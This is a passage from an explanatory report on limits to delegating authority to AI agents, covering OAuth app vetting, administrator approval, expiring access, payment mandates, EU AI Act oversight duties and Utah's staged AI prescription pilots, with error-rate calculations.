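A countdown that lets the agent act unless the user cancels takes almost no effort from her when the agent is right. But it also treats a lack of response as consent. If she goes to lunch when the agent is about to send an email, the email goes out, whereas a permission prompt would hold it until she responded. An experiment comparing the two would therefore need to include people who are busy or away from the screen, as well as people who are watching the countdown.

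## Rules and policies that limit what can be delegated

Prompts and countdowns work only if the user is paying attention, but other limits apply whether or not she is. A platform can reject an app that requests too much access, an employer can decide what to allow instead of leaving it to employees, and a bank can decline payments above a ceiling. Whoever sets these limits still has to set them sensibly, but usually has more time and information than a user in the middle of a task. There is much less evidence on how much harm these limits prevent than on how people respond to prompts.

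### Google's checks on apps that read email

Google classes the scopes that give wide access to a person's data as restricted. Before a developer can offer the general public an app that uses one, the app has to pass a review, which Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes:

1. The developer shows that the app is of a type that Google permits to use the scope.
2. The developer explains why a narrower scope wouldn't be enough, and sends a video of the consent screen and of what the app does with the data.
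3. If the app can access the data through an outside server, an independent assessor approved by Google checks that the developer handles it securely and can delete it on request.
4. The developer repeats the assessment at least every 12 months to keep the access.

Google's approval process can take several weeks. An unapproved app that uses scopes that require approval shows its users a warning and can have no more than 100 users over its lifetime, according to Google's help pages.

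The trouble and expense of a security assessment may lead some developers to request less access before any user sees the request. In *OAuth Verification Stuck*, a post on Google's developer forum, one team says it dropped its request to read Gmail after Google asked for an assessment, because its app didn't really need the access. That is what the rule should achieve, but this is one anecdote, and Google's rules don't include figures on how often it happens.

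Most of the marketplace apps that Li and colleagues examined requested more access than they needed, so vetting lets a lot of unnecessary access through. Not all of those apps used restricted scopes, so the finding doesn't measure how well the review works. But a reviewer can't require a narrower scope if none exists. Uber, for example, could truthfully say that no narrower scope would let it find flight confirmations.

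The assessment also concerns how a developer protects data, so an agent could pass it and still send the wrong email. Google exempts apps with only a few users whom the developer knows personally, so someone who sets up an agent for her own mailbox needs no review.

### Administrator approval at work

Microsoft has gradually stopped employees from connecting outside apps to their work accounts by themselves. Microsoft (2025) announced that from July of that year, any outside app requesting access to an organization's files and sites would need an administrator's approval by default. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended the requirement to content in its email and chat services that autumn, and Microsoft (2026) extended it to more permissions, mainly for contacts and tasks, in June 2026.

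Employees can still connect popular mail apps that Microsoft has approved. Organizations that wrote their own consent policies keep them, and apps that already had access keep it, including any assistant that someone connected in 2024 and forgot. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends a stricter rule that lets only administrators approve outside apps, according to Maester, a tool that tests Microsoft security settings.

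How much this helps depends on the administrator. In the earlier example of a firm with 400 employees, one in 200 would give an untested AI tool full access, and the chance that at least one did so was 87 percent. If an administrator now sees each request and refuses a share d of them, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.005 × (1 − d))^400

It falls to 18 percent if an administrator refuses 90 percent of these requests, but only to 82 percent if the administrator is no better than Anthropic's professional testers, who blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The formula treats each request as a separate decision, but an administrator can also approve an app for the whole organization at once, so a single mistake may expose everyone.

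An administrator has an advantage over the testers because she can take a day to investigate a tool. A rule like Microsoft's might have stopped the broad grant behind the Vercel breach. Microsoft's announcements contain no figures on how many requests administrators refuse or whether fewer firms lose data. A study of the rule's effect would also have to count employees who respond to a refusal by copying company documents into a personal account.

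### Access that expires

Providers can end an app's access after a period of disuse, and most of the providers Li and colleagues compared wait six months. If a traveller connects an app for a two-week trip and never opens it again, a six-month rule lets the app keep its access for about 180 days after it stops being useful to her. A 30-day rule would cut that to 30 days without her having to do anything.

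Most people would probably not object to a shorter expiry period. Balash and colleagues found that people were much more likely to want an app removed if they hadn't used it in the past month. But the researchers didn't compare expiry rules, so it is unknown how much harm a shorter period would prevent.

Disuse is also harder to define for an agent. An assistant that checks the traveller's email every night for new bookings is never idle, even if she stopped reading its messages a year ago. A provider can see that the app has fetched her data, but can't easily tell whether the app is still useful to her.

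A fixed end date solves that problem, but the user sees another consent screen each time access runs out. People who see the same screen every month may learn to approve it by habit. Fixed dates therefore suit jobs with an obvious end, like a trip or a tax return, better than a permanent email assistant.

### Spending limits and signed mandates

A payment limit reduces the possible loss. It has to cover total spending as well as each purchase, because an agent with a $50 limit per purchase can spend $500 in a day by buying ten things. A monthly limit of $200 caps the loss at $200 a month, whatever the agent does wrong. Neither limit would stop smaller mistakes, such as the $25 lounge pass in Yan's experiment.

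Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses a signed record of what the user wanted, called a mandate. In the original design, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs instructions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline for concert tickets. The signature lets a shop or bank check that nobody has altered the instructions.

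A signature doesn't prove that the user thought about what she signed. Someone who approves baskets by habit will sign them by habit too, and a vague instruction leaves the agent as much freedom as a vague standing rule. Signed mandates should make disputes easier to settle, since the purchase can be compared with the record. Finding out whether they reduce unwanted purchases would need an experiment like Yan's with real money.

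Mandates and logs are more useful if other companies can tell which agent is acting and for whom. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical standards are mostly voluntary, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. It also asked for comments on a concept paper about how organizations could identify agents, authorize them and trace their actions, building on existing standards such as OAuth. This work is too new to have measurable effects yet. Better identification would have the same advantages as giving a bot its own account, but the firm would still have to decide how much access the agent should have.

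### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

In some fields the law requires a person to supervise the software. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes this requirement on high-risk systems, including AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit, or serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. The rule would cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but usually not an assistant that answers a company's email.

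The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, to a degree that fits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

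These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how well they work.

Human approvers make a system safer only if they notice its mistakes, and most of Anthropic's testers did not. Critics of oversight duties worry that a firm will add an Approve button, change nothing else, and, when something goes wrong, blame the employee who clicked it. Defenders can reply that adding a button wouldn't be enough to comply, because the Act requires oversight to be effective and overseers to be competent.

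The Act's defenders are right about its text, but it doesn't say what share of errors an overseer has to catch for oversight to be "effective". Being aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about incidents involving agents were no more careful about approving actions than those who didn't. Regulators could clarify the standard by having firms plant errors in the work and report how many their overseers find.

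For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act also generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately. Two reviewers working independently will catch 99 percent of errors if each catches 90 percent, but only 25 percent if each catches 13.6 percent.

### Utah's AI-issued acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a way to give software authority in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot, begun on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

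Accounts of the schedule differ. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about another 500 patients, which would end it around the 600th. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent physicians review each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews in the second and monthly samples of at least 10 percent in the third.

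The state says the AI can advance only if enough patients have signed up, physicians have agreed with at least 95 percent of its decisions, and it has not missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should make it refuse or pass the patient to a person. The AI can also lose authority. After a severe adverse event, which must be reported to the state within 24 hours, physicians go back to reviewing everything.

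Of the three tests of calibration, the pilot best meets the one on harm. The AI can prescribe only mild creams and gels for adults without severe acne, and a patient who reacts badly can stop using them. The state says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The short list limits the damage from choosing the wrong drug, but not from a wrong diagnosis, because even a harmless cream could delay the right treatment for a spot that isn't acne.

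The pilot also gives the system little authority beyond what it needs. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can only choose from approved treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for 12 months, bars the company from selling patients' data or using its exemption for any other service. Few people set limits this tight when they connect an assistant to their email.

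### What 100 or 500 cases can rule out

Reliability is harder to establish. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but agreement isn't the same as being right, and a small number of patients can't reveal a rare error. If a share p of prescriptions contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, even if the physicians notice every error they see:

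| True rate of serious errors | Chance that 100 cases contain none | Chance that 500 cases contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

If physicians find no serious errors in n cases, the AI's serious error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 3 percent after 100 cases and about 0.6 percent after 500. Neither result rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100 serious errors if the AI went on to treat 100,000 people. If the physicians notice only half of the errors, both limits double.

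The requirement of no missed hard stops is a weak test because it depends only on patients who have a hard-stop condition. Suppose five of the first 100 applicants are pregnant and the AI correctly stops all five. That result rules out only miss rates above about 45 percent. Stopping all 25 such patients among 500 would still rule out only rates above 11 percent. The company could test this much better by running the system on invented patients with each condition. It told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which would be far more informative than the pilot's first stage if many of them contained hard stops.

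Sampling in the last stage catches repeated errors better than single ones. If physicians check 10 percent of prescriptions, they have a 10 percent chance of seeing an error that happens once and a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that happens 22 times.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic has processed requests to renew existing prescriptions since late 2025. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of its renewal decisions, or 97 percent after a second physician had reviewed them. The AI would therefore meet Nolla's 95 percent rule only if agreement were counted after the second review. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program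 in Utah*.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since tightened one of the rules. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to move to the next phase, and now needs 250 in each group of medications. With ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have required only 25 prescriptions in each, and 25 prescriptions without an error can't rule out an error rate of 11 percent. With 250, the highest error rate that can't be ruled out is about 1.2 percent.

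The Nolla pilot is too recent to have results. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

### Who pays when an authorized agent does harm

Utah's agreement doesn't allow Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI. The state also requires insurance or self-insurance, and every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out how to divide the loss between the physician and the company, mostly because no one has brought them such a case.

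Outside medicine, a firm that uses software to deal with customers can expect to be held responsible for the software's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A consumer may have less protection when her own agent makes a bad purchase. US rules limit her losses from unauthorized electronic payments, but generally don't count a payment as unauthorized if she gave the person who made it access to her account. It isn't settled how rules written about people apply to software. In the EU, a new directive makes producers liable for defective software in products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the price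 of an unwanted flight.

Who pays for harm affects how carefully companies design their defaults. In the earlier email example, a careful review cost 50 cents and prevented $4.50 of expected harm. If the agent's maker paid for the review but bore only a tenth of the harm, it would spend 50 cents to save 45, so it would have no financial reason to provide the review. If it bore half of the harm, the same 50 cents would save it $2.25.
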